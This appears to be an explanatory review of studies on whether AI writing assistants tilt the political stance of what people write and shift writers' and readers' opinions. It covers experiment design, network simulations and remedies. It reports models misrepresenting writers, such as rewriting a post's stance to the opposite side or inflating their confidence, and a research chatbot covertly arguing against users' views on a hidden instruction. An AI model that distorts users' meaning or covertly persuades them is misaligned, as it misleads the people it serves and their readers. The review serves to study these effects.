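Model raters may also react to the rewording itself. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) tested this with controlled changes to political statements and found that models sometimes changed their judgment of a statement's stance even when the new wording meant the same thing. An assistant's edits consist largely of such changes, so a rater's error could easily be mistaken for a tilt in the assistant.

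Hostility is another likely source of error. After Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had polished a set of messages, Chen and Chen's software could rank them by hostility only 42% as well as it had ranked the originals. It could still identify their topic, and whether they were positive or negative, almost as well as before. Translating the messages into German and back caused much less damage. If opponents of a policy tend to write more angrily than its supporters, a rater who treats anger as a sign of opposition will think polishing has moved the opponents towards support.

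### More neutral essays

The finding about neutrality comes from Abdulhai and colleagues' essay experiment on money and happiness. The 55 participants with access to a model could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of them as light users, who estimated that the model had written less than 40% of their text and whose chat logs were consistent with that estimate, and the other 27 as heavy users. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or neutral.

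The increase of nearly 70% in neutral essays among heavy users is relative. If 40% of the control group's essays were neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. With only 27 heavy users, each essay accounts for almost four percentage points, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. People also chose how heavily to use the model, so heavy users may have differed from the control group to begin with. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would have avoided that problem, though the light users would have diluted any effect.

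Abdulhai and colleagues never asked participants whether they believed that money leads to happiness, so their experiment can't show, as they conclude, that the model's essays don't convey what users think. Before the task, they asked participants about their writing habits and attitudes to AI. Afterwards, they asked about things like satisfaction, creativity and whether the essay was in the participant's own voice, and included an open question about how well it reflected their views. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the control group. Someone who thinks that money helps up to a point might find a neutral essay accurate, even if it didn't sound like them.

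### What happens under a grammar-only instruction

Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much revision changed the meaning of the 86 student essays about self-driving cars. They used embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers, and calculated how far each essay's numbers shifted after revision.

When the models were given only the essay and asked to revise it for grammar, the average shift, measured with one embedding model, was between 0.010 and 0.013. It was roughly three times as large for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini (0.033 and 0.042) when they were also given an expert's comments on the draft. Those comments were meant to help students improve their claims and evidence as well as their wording, so a model that followed them would have changed the content even when asked to revise for grammar. People who paste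 in an essay and ask for a grammar check usually supply no such comments, and without them the average shift was very small.

Even when the average is small, a few errors can be serious, such as the reversal of "perks" and "cons" described earlier. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of such reversals but no count, so it isn't clear how often a user should expect one. They also tested an instruction they call "minimal", but it told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which few people would call a minimal edit.

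An essay's embedding changes when its style changes, so these shifts don't measure tilt. Essays can also move in a shared direction without becoming more for or against self-driving cars. The researchers say the edited essays tended to support the technology, but they base this on reading examples.

A model could tilt what people write without having anything like a political leaning. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, notes that model-written text tends to be more positive in tone than human writing, and that this could turn an argument against something into one for it. In the general revisions studied by Abdulhai and colleagues, the models increased positive wording by 37–54% but also increased negative wording by 24–38%, so the essays became more emotional as well as more positive.

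### More extreme and more confident writers

Röttger and colleagues had far more data and used human raters instead of software. In their main study, 10,017 British readers, who were not told that AI was involved, scored paragraphs by the 1,501 writers on 29 qualities. Each paragraph received about ten sets of ratings. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which a writer clearly preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not have sent the AI version.

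Besides the 4.5-point rise in extremity, AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on the same 100-point scale and slightly less open to changing their views. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT had similar effects overall, so the cause is probably something these products share.

The assistants made writers seem 3.7 points less angry and 9.6 points more optimistic, which fits Chen and Chen's result on hostility. An assistant can remove the anger from a political opinion and still make the writer sound more certain of it, so researchers who measured only tone would think the opinion had become milder.

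Assistance had the largest effect on writers who seemed unsure. Those whose own paragraphs put them at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points with assistance, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6. If the parent from the earlier example expresses doubts about standardized testing, an assistant may well remove them from the text.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that the impressions were less accurate when the writer had used AI. This suggests that the assistant was not correcting writing that understated how strongly people felt.

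A rise in extremity doesn't rule out a tilt. If assistance made supporters of a proposition seem 9 points more extreme and left its opponents unchanged, the average rise in extremity and the tilt would both be 4.5 points. The 100 propositions were balanced between left and right, so the ratings could be used to look for a tilt, but the main results combine both sides.

### A consistent direction

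In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models tilt what people write about 13 contested issues. Eight have weights that anyone can download, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In one task, the models improved real Twitter posts on request, for example by making them more engaging. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. In the other task, the models turned a one-sentence argument into a post. Every model had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

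For each issue, the researchers took up to 200 texts from each side. They used five classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing. The classifiers compare a text's embedding with the average embeddings of texts that people had labelled as for or against.

When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved the Twitter posts, it tilted them on all six issues, in favour of feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. General cheerfulness seems to explain the shifts towards both Clinton and Trump better than a party preference would, but it can't explain everything. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that several models pushed in similar directions, including towards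 gun control and marijuana legalisation and against the death penalty.

The table shows the share of texts that changed sides with Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna on some of the issues, which gives a sense of the size of the effect.

| Issue | Task | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | Improve a post | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
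| Acknowledging climate change | Improve a post | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Atheism | Improve a post | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | Improve a post | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Gun control | Draft from an argument | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | Draft from an argument | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| School uniforms | Draft from an argument | 4.5% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

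Random mistakes by the models or the classifiers would produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, as happened with Trump, so they can't explain 60.8% against 0.4%. Luna changed fewer posts than Gemma on every issue in the table, but on feminism, climate change, gun control and the death penalty it mostly changed them in the same direction.

Some of these changes are real and obvious. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post tagged #AbortionIsMurder and tagged its version #ProChoice. Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, missed the sarcasm in a post that feigned alarm about melting ice and ended in #climatechangehoax, and its version called for climate action. Few people would publish these rewrites. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded all posts that changed sides from their main estimates of tilt, so Gemma's tilt on the six Twitter issues is present even among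 posts that stayed on the writer's side.

The study's weak point is its classifiers, which were right about 87% of the time on the original Twitter posts but only 82% on feminism, the lowest figure for any of the Twitter issues. If many of the posts against feminism were hostile, polishing would have removed a cue that distinguished them from supportive posts, and the classifiers might have labelled the politer versions as feminist. The researchers did check that their scores respond to real changes by telling Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, and the tilts moved in the expected directions. But classifiers that scored all polished text as too favourable to feminism would pass that check too. Blind ratings by people, like those in Röttger and colleagues' study, would be a better test, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving people in future work.

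The scores also reflect how confident the classifiers are, which isn't the same as how strong an opinion is. One post asked Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails but ended with a hashtag about still voting for her. Its score rose from 0.72 to 0.98 after Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved it. The new version was more enthusiastic, but it was also easier to recognise as support.

The models' stated opinions did not predict the tilts in their edits very well. The researchers had each model write a statement about every issue, and the opinions in those statements correlated only moderately (0.41) with the tilts in its edits. For example, the models wrote favourable statements about atheism but tended to shift posts against it when editing.

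#### The product's own instructions

A product's tilt can also come from instructions its maker gives the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues found an example in X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the Grok model to give readers background on other people's posts. The feature isn't a writing assistant, but X has published its instructions to Grok, so the researchers could reproduce the feature and remove the instructions one at a time.

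Grok wrote background statements for 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. The statements backed the post's position 35% of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts. Most of the gap came from an instruction telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without that instruction, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Testing the underlying model alone would have missed this effect, so the open models' tilts may differ from those of the products built on them.

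### Why the studies reach different results

The three results don't contradict each other, because the models had different tasks. In the essay experiment, people could give the model a question without an opinion, so it had no position to preserve. Röttger and colleagues' assistants always received the writer's position, and most had to expand a rating or a few bullet points into a full paragraph of argument. The models in the third study worked on short posts, many of them rude, sarcastic or ambiguous, and were sometimes asked to make the posts more engaging.

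Even the neutrality probably depends on the question. *IssueBench* tested GPT-4o mini, the model the essay writers used, on 212 issues, with 1,000 differently worded requests for each. On 69 issues most of its texts were neutral, but on 111 most leaned the same way. Hardly anyone would want a neutral text on some of these, such as domestic violence, but most issues in the collection are politically contested. If Abdulhai and colleagues had chosen another question, their heavy users might have submitted unusually one-sided essays.

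The outcome measures also differ. An assistant that turned drafts at +0.6 and −0.6 into posts at +0.9 and −0.5 would have a tilt of +0.2 and would raise extremity by 0.1. The same assistant might write a neutral essay if given only the topic. Three research teams could correctly describe it as neutral, polarising or biased, depending on what they asked it to do and how they scored the result.

### Do ordinary assistants change what their users believe?

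All of this evidence concerns text. No published trial appears to have shown that writing with an unmodified commercial assistant, rather than without one, changed people's own attitudes to the issue. The field moves quickly, so there may be one that is not yet widely known.

Two of the studies came close to directly testing whether ordinary assistants shift writers' opinions. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned people to write with or without a model, but never asked for their opinion on the question. Röttger and colleagues asked for opinions before the writing began but did not report asking again, and they had no control group because every writer received an AI paragraph. A direct test would combine the first study's control group with the second study's opinion question, asked both before and after writing.

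Two studies have examined the attitudes of people who talk with ordinary models, rather than write with them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people gave their views on policy proposals before and after discussing them with one of six models for two to ten messages. The study tested whether their opinions changed in the same way as those of people in organised public deliberations. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that used the models the researchers had measured as most liberal and most conservative on each topic.

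Scaling down the shift in the social media experiment to match an ordinary assistant's tilt would be a poor way to estimate the missing result, because the Cornell assistants pushed everyone in one group the same way, whereas an ordinary assistant mostly follows the writer. If it makes both supporters' and opponents' posts sound more certain, both groups might become more certain too. On a five-point scale, supporters might go from 4.0 to 4.2 and opponents from 2.0 to 1.8. The average would stay at 3.0, so comparing only averages would not detect either change.

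The three 2026 studies of tilt tested drafting and editing, while the Cornell experiments on attitudes used inline suggestions. Arnold and colleagues found a positive lean in ordinary predictive text, but that was in 2018, with a simple model and restaurant reviews. Nobody seems to have measured whether the autocomplete in today's email programs and word processors leans to one side when people write about politics.

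## How could a shift across a whole population be detected?

In the Cornell experiments, everyone in the assisted group wrote about the issue with the assistant. In a whole country, most people won't write about any given issue in a given month, so the average effect is smaller. If an assistant shifts its users' opinions by 0.2 standard deviations, and 5% of people use it to write about the issue, the average shift across the population is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 standard deviations. By the sample-size rule given earlier, detecting that shift takes about 157,000 people per group.

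| Share of people who write about the issue with the assistant | Average shift if those people move by 0.2 | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 392 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 9,800 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 3.9 million |

On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations is half a percentage point. That could decide a close election, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Even with a poll large enough to detect the change, researchers couldn't tell what caused it, because news and campaigns often move opinion by more than half a point.

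### A field experiment with a persuasive chatbot

No published field study seems to have measured whether a writing assistant changes its users' opinions in everyday use. The nearest one, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested a chatbot. The researchers built it themselves and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into groups. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone, without conditions) whenever the subject came up naturally.

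These participants moved towards the side the chatbot argued for by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with people who used the unmodified version. The margin of error runs from almost zero to 0.07. At the end, some users of the unmodified chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Part of that gap arose because many participants did not encounter the arguments. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money, yet after five weeks the topic had come up for only a third of the participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction. The researchers then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60%. But even the people who encountered the arguments moved by only about 0.07. The chatbot's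 remarks on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversations.

Seven weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The effect was larger, at about 0.1, among the quarter of participants for whom a suitable subject had come up within a day of the final survey. This may mean the influence fades quickly, although the researchers caution that these people were not a random group.

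A writing assistant might persuade users more effectively than this chatbot, because its suggestions concern an issue the user has already chosen to write about, and the user puts some of them into their own words. But it would have fewer chances to persuade them. The chatbot could raise basic income when somebody asked about their savings, whereas a slanted suggestion about standardized testing reaches only people who are writing about schools. On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

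The experiment suggests that measuring opinions repeatedly beforehand can make small shifts detectable. Velez and colleagues had asked participants about basic income up to six times before the hidden instruction began, and adjusting for those answers gave a standard error of 0.018. Without the earlier answers, a comparison of the roughly 2,600 people who finished would have had a standard error of about 0.04, larger than the effect itself.

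### Holdout groups inside a product

A company that makes a writing assistant can run a cleaner test than anyone else because it decides who gets which version. It can randomly assign some users to a holdout group, which goes without a feature or stays on an older version, and survey them alongside everyone else. Comparing the groups' answers gives the average effect of having access to the feature, across both heavy users and people who never use it.

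Twitter did something similar when it introduced a personalized timeline in 2016. It kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old reverse-chronological timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the new timeline. The study measured whose posts each group saw and did not survey users' opinions. Still, a company with a holdout group that large could survey 157,000 people if about one in twelve responded.

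The comparison depends on what the holdout group has instead. If its members have no assistant, the difference combines the effect of the slant with the effect of having any help, as in the Cornell control groups. Some will also use a competitor's assistant, which shrinks the difference. The feature may also change during the test. Huszár and colleagues note that Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so by the end of their study the personalized timeline had changed from the one users received in 2016.

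The holdout group should also exist before the feature launches. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports two simultaneous experiments on X, one that switched the algorithmic feed on and one that switched it off. Switching it on changed people's political opinions, but switching it off had no comparable effect. According to the University of St.Gallen, this was because people who lost the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. Andrea Costa, writing for Bocconi University, notes that an earlier study with Meta turned off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election and found no measurable effect on attitudes.

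If writing assistants work in the same way, a company that took one away from existing users might find no change, because their opinions had already shifted and would not shift back. The X experiment also suggests asking about specific policies, because it found strong effects on opinions about current issues but none on which party people said they supported.

A company can avoid much of the dilution by comparing only the users who start writing about the issue. In the holdout group, the software would record that somebody had begun a post about standardized testing but show no suggestions. If 5% of users in each group do this, the company needs about 7,800 users per group to find the 392 it has to survey, instead of 157,000. This works only if the assistant doesn't affect who starts writing about testing. Somebody who has already seen suggestions about testing may return to the subject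 because of them, so the company should select people by the first post they begin. The software would also have to detect the topic of people's unfinished writing, which many users would dislike.

### Encouragement designs

Researchers outside the company can't withhold a writing assistant from people, but they can encourage a random half of their participants to use it, for example with a free subscription or a short tutorial. In this encouragement design, everyone remains free to use the assistant or not.

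Suppose 30% of people without an invitation use the assistant to write about an issue, and 50% of those with one do. The invitation has raised use by 20 percentage points. If the assistant shifts its users' opinions by 0.2 standard deviations, the two groups will differ by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the experiment needs about 9,800 people per group to detect that difference. Researchers then divide the difference by the increase in use, 0.04 ÷ 0.2, to recover the effect of 0.2, which also multiplies the error by five. With 9,800 people per group, the margin of error puts the effect between about 0.06 and 0.34.

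The result applies only to people who use the assistant because of the invitation, not to those who would have used it anyway or those who won't use it even when invited. The division also assumes that the invitation changes opinions only by increasing the number of people who use the assistant. A tutorial that demonstrated the assistant with a paragraph in favour of testing would violate this assumption, and so would a subscription that led existing users to write with it twice as often. Finally, the division assumes that the invitation doesn't put anyone off using the assistant.

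Velez and colleagues used the same division. They randomized a hidden instruction instead of an invitation, but many participants never encountered its arguments. The instruction raised the share who encountered them by 51 percentage points. Dividing its average effect across all participants, 0.034, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among people who encountered the arguments.

Recruitment may be the hardest part. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand (4,423) completed the first survey and enrolled. At that rate, finding 19,600 people for the encouragement experiment would take about 22 million emails. If the experiment used a baseline answer that correlated 0.8 with the final answer, it would need only about 7,000 people, or about eight million emails.

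### Rollouts and bans

Companies often release a feature in some countries before others, which lets researchers compare how opinion changes in each group. Suppose support for standardized testing rises from 50% to 53% in the countries that get a new assistant first, and from 48% to 50% in a country that gets it later. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the second change (2 points) from the first (3 points) and attributes the remaining percentage point to the assistant. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the countries and any trend they share. The analysis assumes that without the assistant, opinion would have changed by the same amount in both places.

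*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used such a delay at Change.org, a petition website. In October 2023, the site gave all its users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafted a petition from a short description. Users in Australia got it eleven weeks later. The researchers, who include Mor Naaman of the Cornell group, collected 1.5 million petitions and checked that the countries had followed similar trends before the launch.

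Access to the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, previously 110 words long, and made petitions more similar to one another. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote more than half the petitions in the countries that had it. They defined the treatment as access to the tool, so their result doesn't depend on correctly identifying which petitions the tool wrote. But they studied only the petitions and how readers responded to them, and did not ask petition writers what they believed.

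The same eleven weeks would have been a poor time to study opinions. Australia held a national referendum on Indigenous representation on 14 October 2023, less than two weeks after the launch elsewhere. Any change in Australians' views on related issues would have looked like an effect of the writing tool in the opposite direction. Surveying more Australians wouldn't help, because they all lived through the same campaign. A company could solve this problem by releasing the tool in dozens of regions in random order.

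Sudden losses of access allow a similar comparison. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 to study programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the first two business days of the ban, Italian users became less likely to release software, relative to users elsewhere. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied the same ban and repeated the analysis for dates in April 2022, to check whether the method would find an effect when there was no ban.

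Bans are less useful for studying opinions. A programmer's output can fall the day a tool disappears, but someone an assistant has persuaded will probably stay persuaded, as the people on X seem to have done. Researchers would also need a survey already under way in the country when the ban began, and an outage of a few hours would be too short to be useful.

### Survey panels linked to usage logs

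Researchers can also survey the same people repeatedly and ask for their chat histories, which show what they wrote about and what the AI replied. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT conversations, donated them to the researchers and filled in a survey about their use.

Few people agree to donate their chat histories and have them linked to other records. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible participants donated their ChatGPT history. The researchers invited the 767 back to link those histories to other records and ended up with 425. All of them were regular ChatGPT users who had taken part in paid research, and they were unusually willing to share private conversations.

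A panel of this kind can show whether people's opinions move after they write about an issue with an assistant, and whether they move towards the side its text favoured, but not whether the assistant caused the change. For example, a parent whose child has just failed a test may become more hostile to testing and also start writing about it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of methods for studying people's use of AI over time, makes the same point about conversation logs in general, which are realistic but not designed to reveal causes.

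Donated chat histories also leave out inline suggestions in email programs and word processors, including rejected ones that may still have influenced the user. Panels would be more useful if researchers randomly invited some members to use the assistant. The random invitation would support a causal conclusion, and the logs would show how much people used the assistant and what it suggested.

### When users influence the comparison group

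All these designs compare people who have an assistant with people who don't, but the people without one still read what the others write. This problem, called interference, can hide much of the effect that matters to a society.

Suppose a discussion site gives half its users a slanted writing assistant. The assistant shifts those users' opinions by an average of 0.04 standard deviations, and their posts then shift everyone who reads the site by 0.03. Users with the assistant have moved by 0.07 and the others by 0.03. Comparing the two groups gives a difference of 0.04, which leaves out the 0.03 shift they share.

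Huszár and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their Twitter study. People with the chronological timeline still saw posts shared by people with the personalized one, so the measured differences probably understate the algorithm's effect. Interference could also exaggerate a difference if the slanted posts irritated people without the assistant and their opinions moved the other way. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites recent evidence that AI's influence carries over into later conversations between people, including the words they use and what they pay attention to.

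The usual method is to randomize whole communities, such as schools, towns or online forums, so that most of what people read comes from others in the same condition. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) did this on a small scale, giving discussion groups different kinds of AI help, such as feedback on drafts or suggested replies. Participants answered questions before and after about AI itself, such as whether it can make discussions less polarizing. To study opinion shift, researchers would have to ask about the issue under discussion, both before and after.

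Randomizing communities instead of individuals requires many more people, because members of a community resemble one another and each additional member adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of people surveyed per community and *r* is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between communities. With 500 people per community and an *r* of 0.01, the factor is about 6. Detecting an average shift of 0.04 then takes about 59,000 people per group instead of 9,800, or about 118 communities per group. Adding communities helps more than surveying more people in each. Some influence will still spread between communities, since people read things from outside their own town or forum.

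### How assisted text affects its readers

Readers may matter more than writers, because one post can reach many of them. Röttger and colleagues found that their assistants made writers seem more extreme and more confident, and ran two further experiments to test how this affects readers. They used pairs from their main study, each containing a person's own paragraph and the AI-assisted version of the same opinion. They chose the 200 pairs in which the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

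In the larger experiment, 7,996 British adults rated their agreement with each of five political propositions from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph. Four of the paragraphs were about the proposition, and one was off-topic for comparison. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than the writers' own paragraphs did. This advantage rose to 2.87 points where the AI had misrepresented the writer most and was undetectable where it had done so least.

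The other experiment measured trust. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them pass any part of it to the author. The readers were told that the author would receive three times whatever they passed on and could decide how much to return. They passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 0.58 pence at low distortion and 2.49 pence at high distortion.

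The comparison between AI-assisted and unassisted text is fair, since both paragraphs in a pair came from the same person. It is less clear that distortion explains why the AI-assisted text was more persuasive, because the researchers chose pairs by how much distortion had occurred rather than assigning it at random. Their main study had found the largest distortions where the writer's own paragraph made a weak impression. In those pairs, the AI version may have been more persuasive partly because the original was so poor.

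If readers' answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, 1.41 points would be about 0.05 standard deviations. That would be a quarter of the shift in people who wrote with the critical or favourable assistant in the social media experiment, so about four readers together would move as much as one writer. But this extra persuasion pushes readers towards whatever position the writer holds. If supporters and opponents of testing use assistants equally, have equally many readers and gain equally from the help, average opinion doesn't move unless the assistants also tilt the text. It also moves if one side uses assistants more.

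Text that persuades people in an experiment may also have less effect elsewhere. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' experiments did not have to find the paragraph or choose to read it. On Change.org, independent raters judged petitions written after the AI tool arrived much more persuasive than earlier ones (*d* = 0.86), but the petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or attract a comment. Corpus and colleagues suggest that writers may feel less attached to a petition the AI drafted, and so do less to promote it.

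### Simulating a whole network

Nobody has measured how these influences add up across a population, so Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled it. They had already measured how language models shift the opinions expressed in posts that the models edit, and they put those measured shifts into a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread.

Everyone in the model has a starting opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and some degree of stubbornness. In each round, people form a new opinion by averaging their starting opinion with the opinions they perceive in other people's posts:

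new opinion = stubbornness × starting opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × average perceived opinion

People perceive one another's opinions correctly unless an AI edits their posts, in which case they perceive the opinion in the edited post. Suppose the parent from the earlier example starts at 0.3 on standardized testing, has a stubbornness of 0.3, and follows people whose opinions average 0.5. Without AI, the parent moves to 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44. If an assistant makes every post seem 0.1 more favourable, the parent moves to 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51. The parent's next post starts from 0.51, and the assistant makes that post seem 0.1 more favourable too.

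This repetition can amplify a small tilt. Tsirtsis and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case in which everybody uses the assistant, everybody is equally stubborn, and influence is evenly balanced across the network. The assistant keeps a fraction *m* of the original opinion and fills in the rest from a fixed position of its own. If *λ* is stubbornness, the final shift in average opinion equals the average tilt the assistant would add to people's starting opinions, multiplied by:

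(1 − *λ*) ÷ (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

Whether a social network amplifies an assistant's bias depends largely on how stubborn people are. With *m* at 0.9 and a stubbornness of 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9. If people are easily swayed, with a stubbornness of 0.1, it rises to 4.7. With a stubbornness of 0.6, it falls to about 0.6, so the network shrinks the bias.

The researchers also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million connections. They used the tilts they had measured in Google's Gemma 3 12B and assumed that a fixed share of users, often 60%, edited every post with it. In the simulations about abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial tilt.

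Wachter and colleagues gave their summary of this work a headline about AI manipulating opinion at scale, and they explain below it that the spread of opinion comes from simulations. The simulations use a real list of who follows whom and real edits by Gemma, but Tsirtsis and colleagues assigned the opinions at random, so a user's friends were no more likely than strangers to agree with that user. They also chose the levels of stubbornness. People in the model always move towards what they read, never argue back, and never suspect that a post differs slightly from its author's view. The 60% figure is far above the 15% of American adults in Fuqua and Townsend's survey who wrote a paragraph or more with AI at least weekly.

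Experiments and real-world data give some support to the underlying model without AI, and the researchers also tried a version in which stubbornness and AI use change over time. But a simulation only shows what would happen if its assumptions were true. The ratio of 8.9 is also the largest across many settings, and a ratio can be large because the initial tilt is small. In the model, the assistant changes what readers see but doesn't directly influence the writer, so the model leaves out the effect in the Cornell experiments. Researchers could test whether the amplification is real by randomizing assistants across communities and checking whether opinions move further over several months than after one session.

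### What large collections of text can show

Millions of people publish their writing, so researchers can study changes in language without recruiting anyone. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language webpages for the Pew Research Center. In July 2026, 10% of the pages they sampled showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, more than a third did.

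Pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, show roughly how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI text. It flagged about 1% of the .com pages sampled from that year, compared with roughly 9% of those from 2026. False alarms at that rate can't explain the increase. The detector may also miss AI text that people have edited heavily.

The amount of AI text on the web is a poor guide to how much of it people read. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that about four-fifths of the growth in AI text came from pages on peripheral sites, which have few links to well-connected ones. The most central sites had the lowest share.

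Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined stories on Reddit, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. For each month, they calculated how much the complexity of the writing varied from one text to another. In all three collections, this variation declined after ChatGPT's release.

The timing alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Variation among the abstracts had been falling for years before ChatGPT's release, though it fell faster afterwards. Changes in the amount of AI text predicted later changes in variation for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. For the stories, the best-fitting delay was 20 months, but the data cover only about 24 months after the release, so that result rests on little evidence.

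An experiment by Sourati and colleagues supports the causal claim better. They had three language models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT, and the texts then varied less in complexity. Their meaning stayed close to the original, with 87% of the similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1. People's writing can therefore become more alike while its meaning stays much the same.

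Researchers could go further and classify the position each text takes, which would measure expressed opinion more closely. Suppose a forum has 500 posts for standardized testing and 500 against. If opponents write 150 of their posts with an assistant, and it turns 15 of those into support, the forum will have 515 posts in favour and 485 against. An analyst would see a small swing towards testing, but every writer might hold the same view as before. The count would also change if supporters posted more often because the assistant saved them time. To find out whether anyone's attitude had changed, the analyst would have to ask the people who wrote the posts and the people who read them.

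## Do warnings, instructions or design changes reduce the influence?

Researchers have tried to reduce a slanted writing assistant's influence by warning people about the slant, instructing the model to respect the writer's position, filtering its output, and changing when or where its suggestions appear. They seem to have measured writers' attitudes only when testing warnings.

| Remedy | Effect on writers' attitudes | Effect on text or on readers' impressions |
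|---|---|---|
| Warning before writing, or explanation afterwards | No reduction found | Not reported |
| Pop-up about how AI distorts writing | Not tested | No reliable change in editing or in preference for the AI text |
| Instruction to preserve the writer's stance | Not tested | Slightly less exaggeration, not statistically significant |
| Choosing the best of several AI drafts | Not tested | Exaggeration cut by about half |
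| Writer lists ideas before seeing the AI's | Not tested | Less overlap with the AI's ideas |
| Comments beside the text instead of a chat panel | Not tested | Smaller blocks of pasted text |
| Suggestions only on request, or in a sidebar | Not tested | Only users' experience studied |
| Several suggestions with different stances | Not tested | Not tested |

### Warning people about a slanted co-writer

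Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings in their second experiment, which covered four issues. According to Dolan, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and debriefed others immediately after it. The debriefing presumably came before the final opinion questions, or it couldn't have affected the answers. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this was a surprise, because people in the first experiment had mostly failed to notice the bias, so pointing it out seemed likely to help.

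Published accounts differ on what the warning said. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman says the team told people the AI "is going to be (or was) biased", but the article describes a warning about misinformation. Science News compares the warning to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes.

Warnings about mistakes and warnings about bias call for different checks. For example, an assistant might suggest that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. A user looking for mistakes might confirm that the amendment prohibits such punishment, and trust the assistant more. To check for bias, the user would have to think of the arguments the assistant left out.

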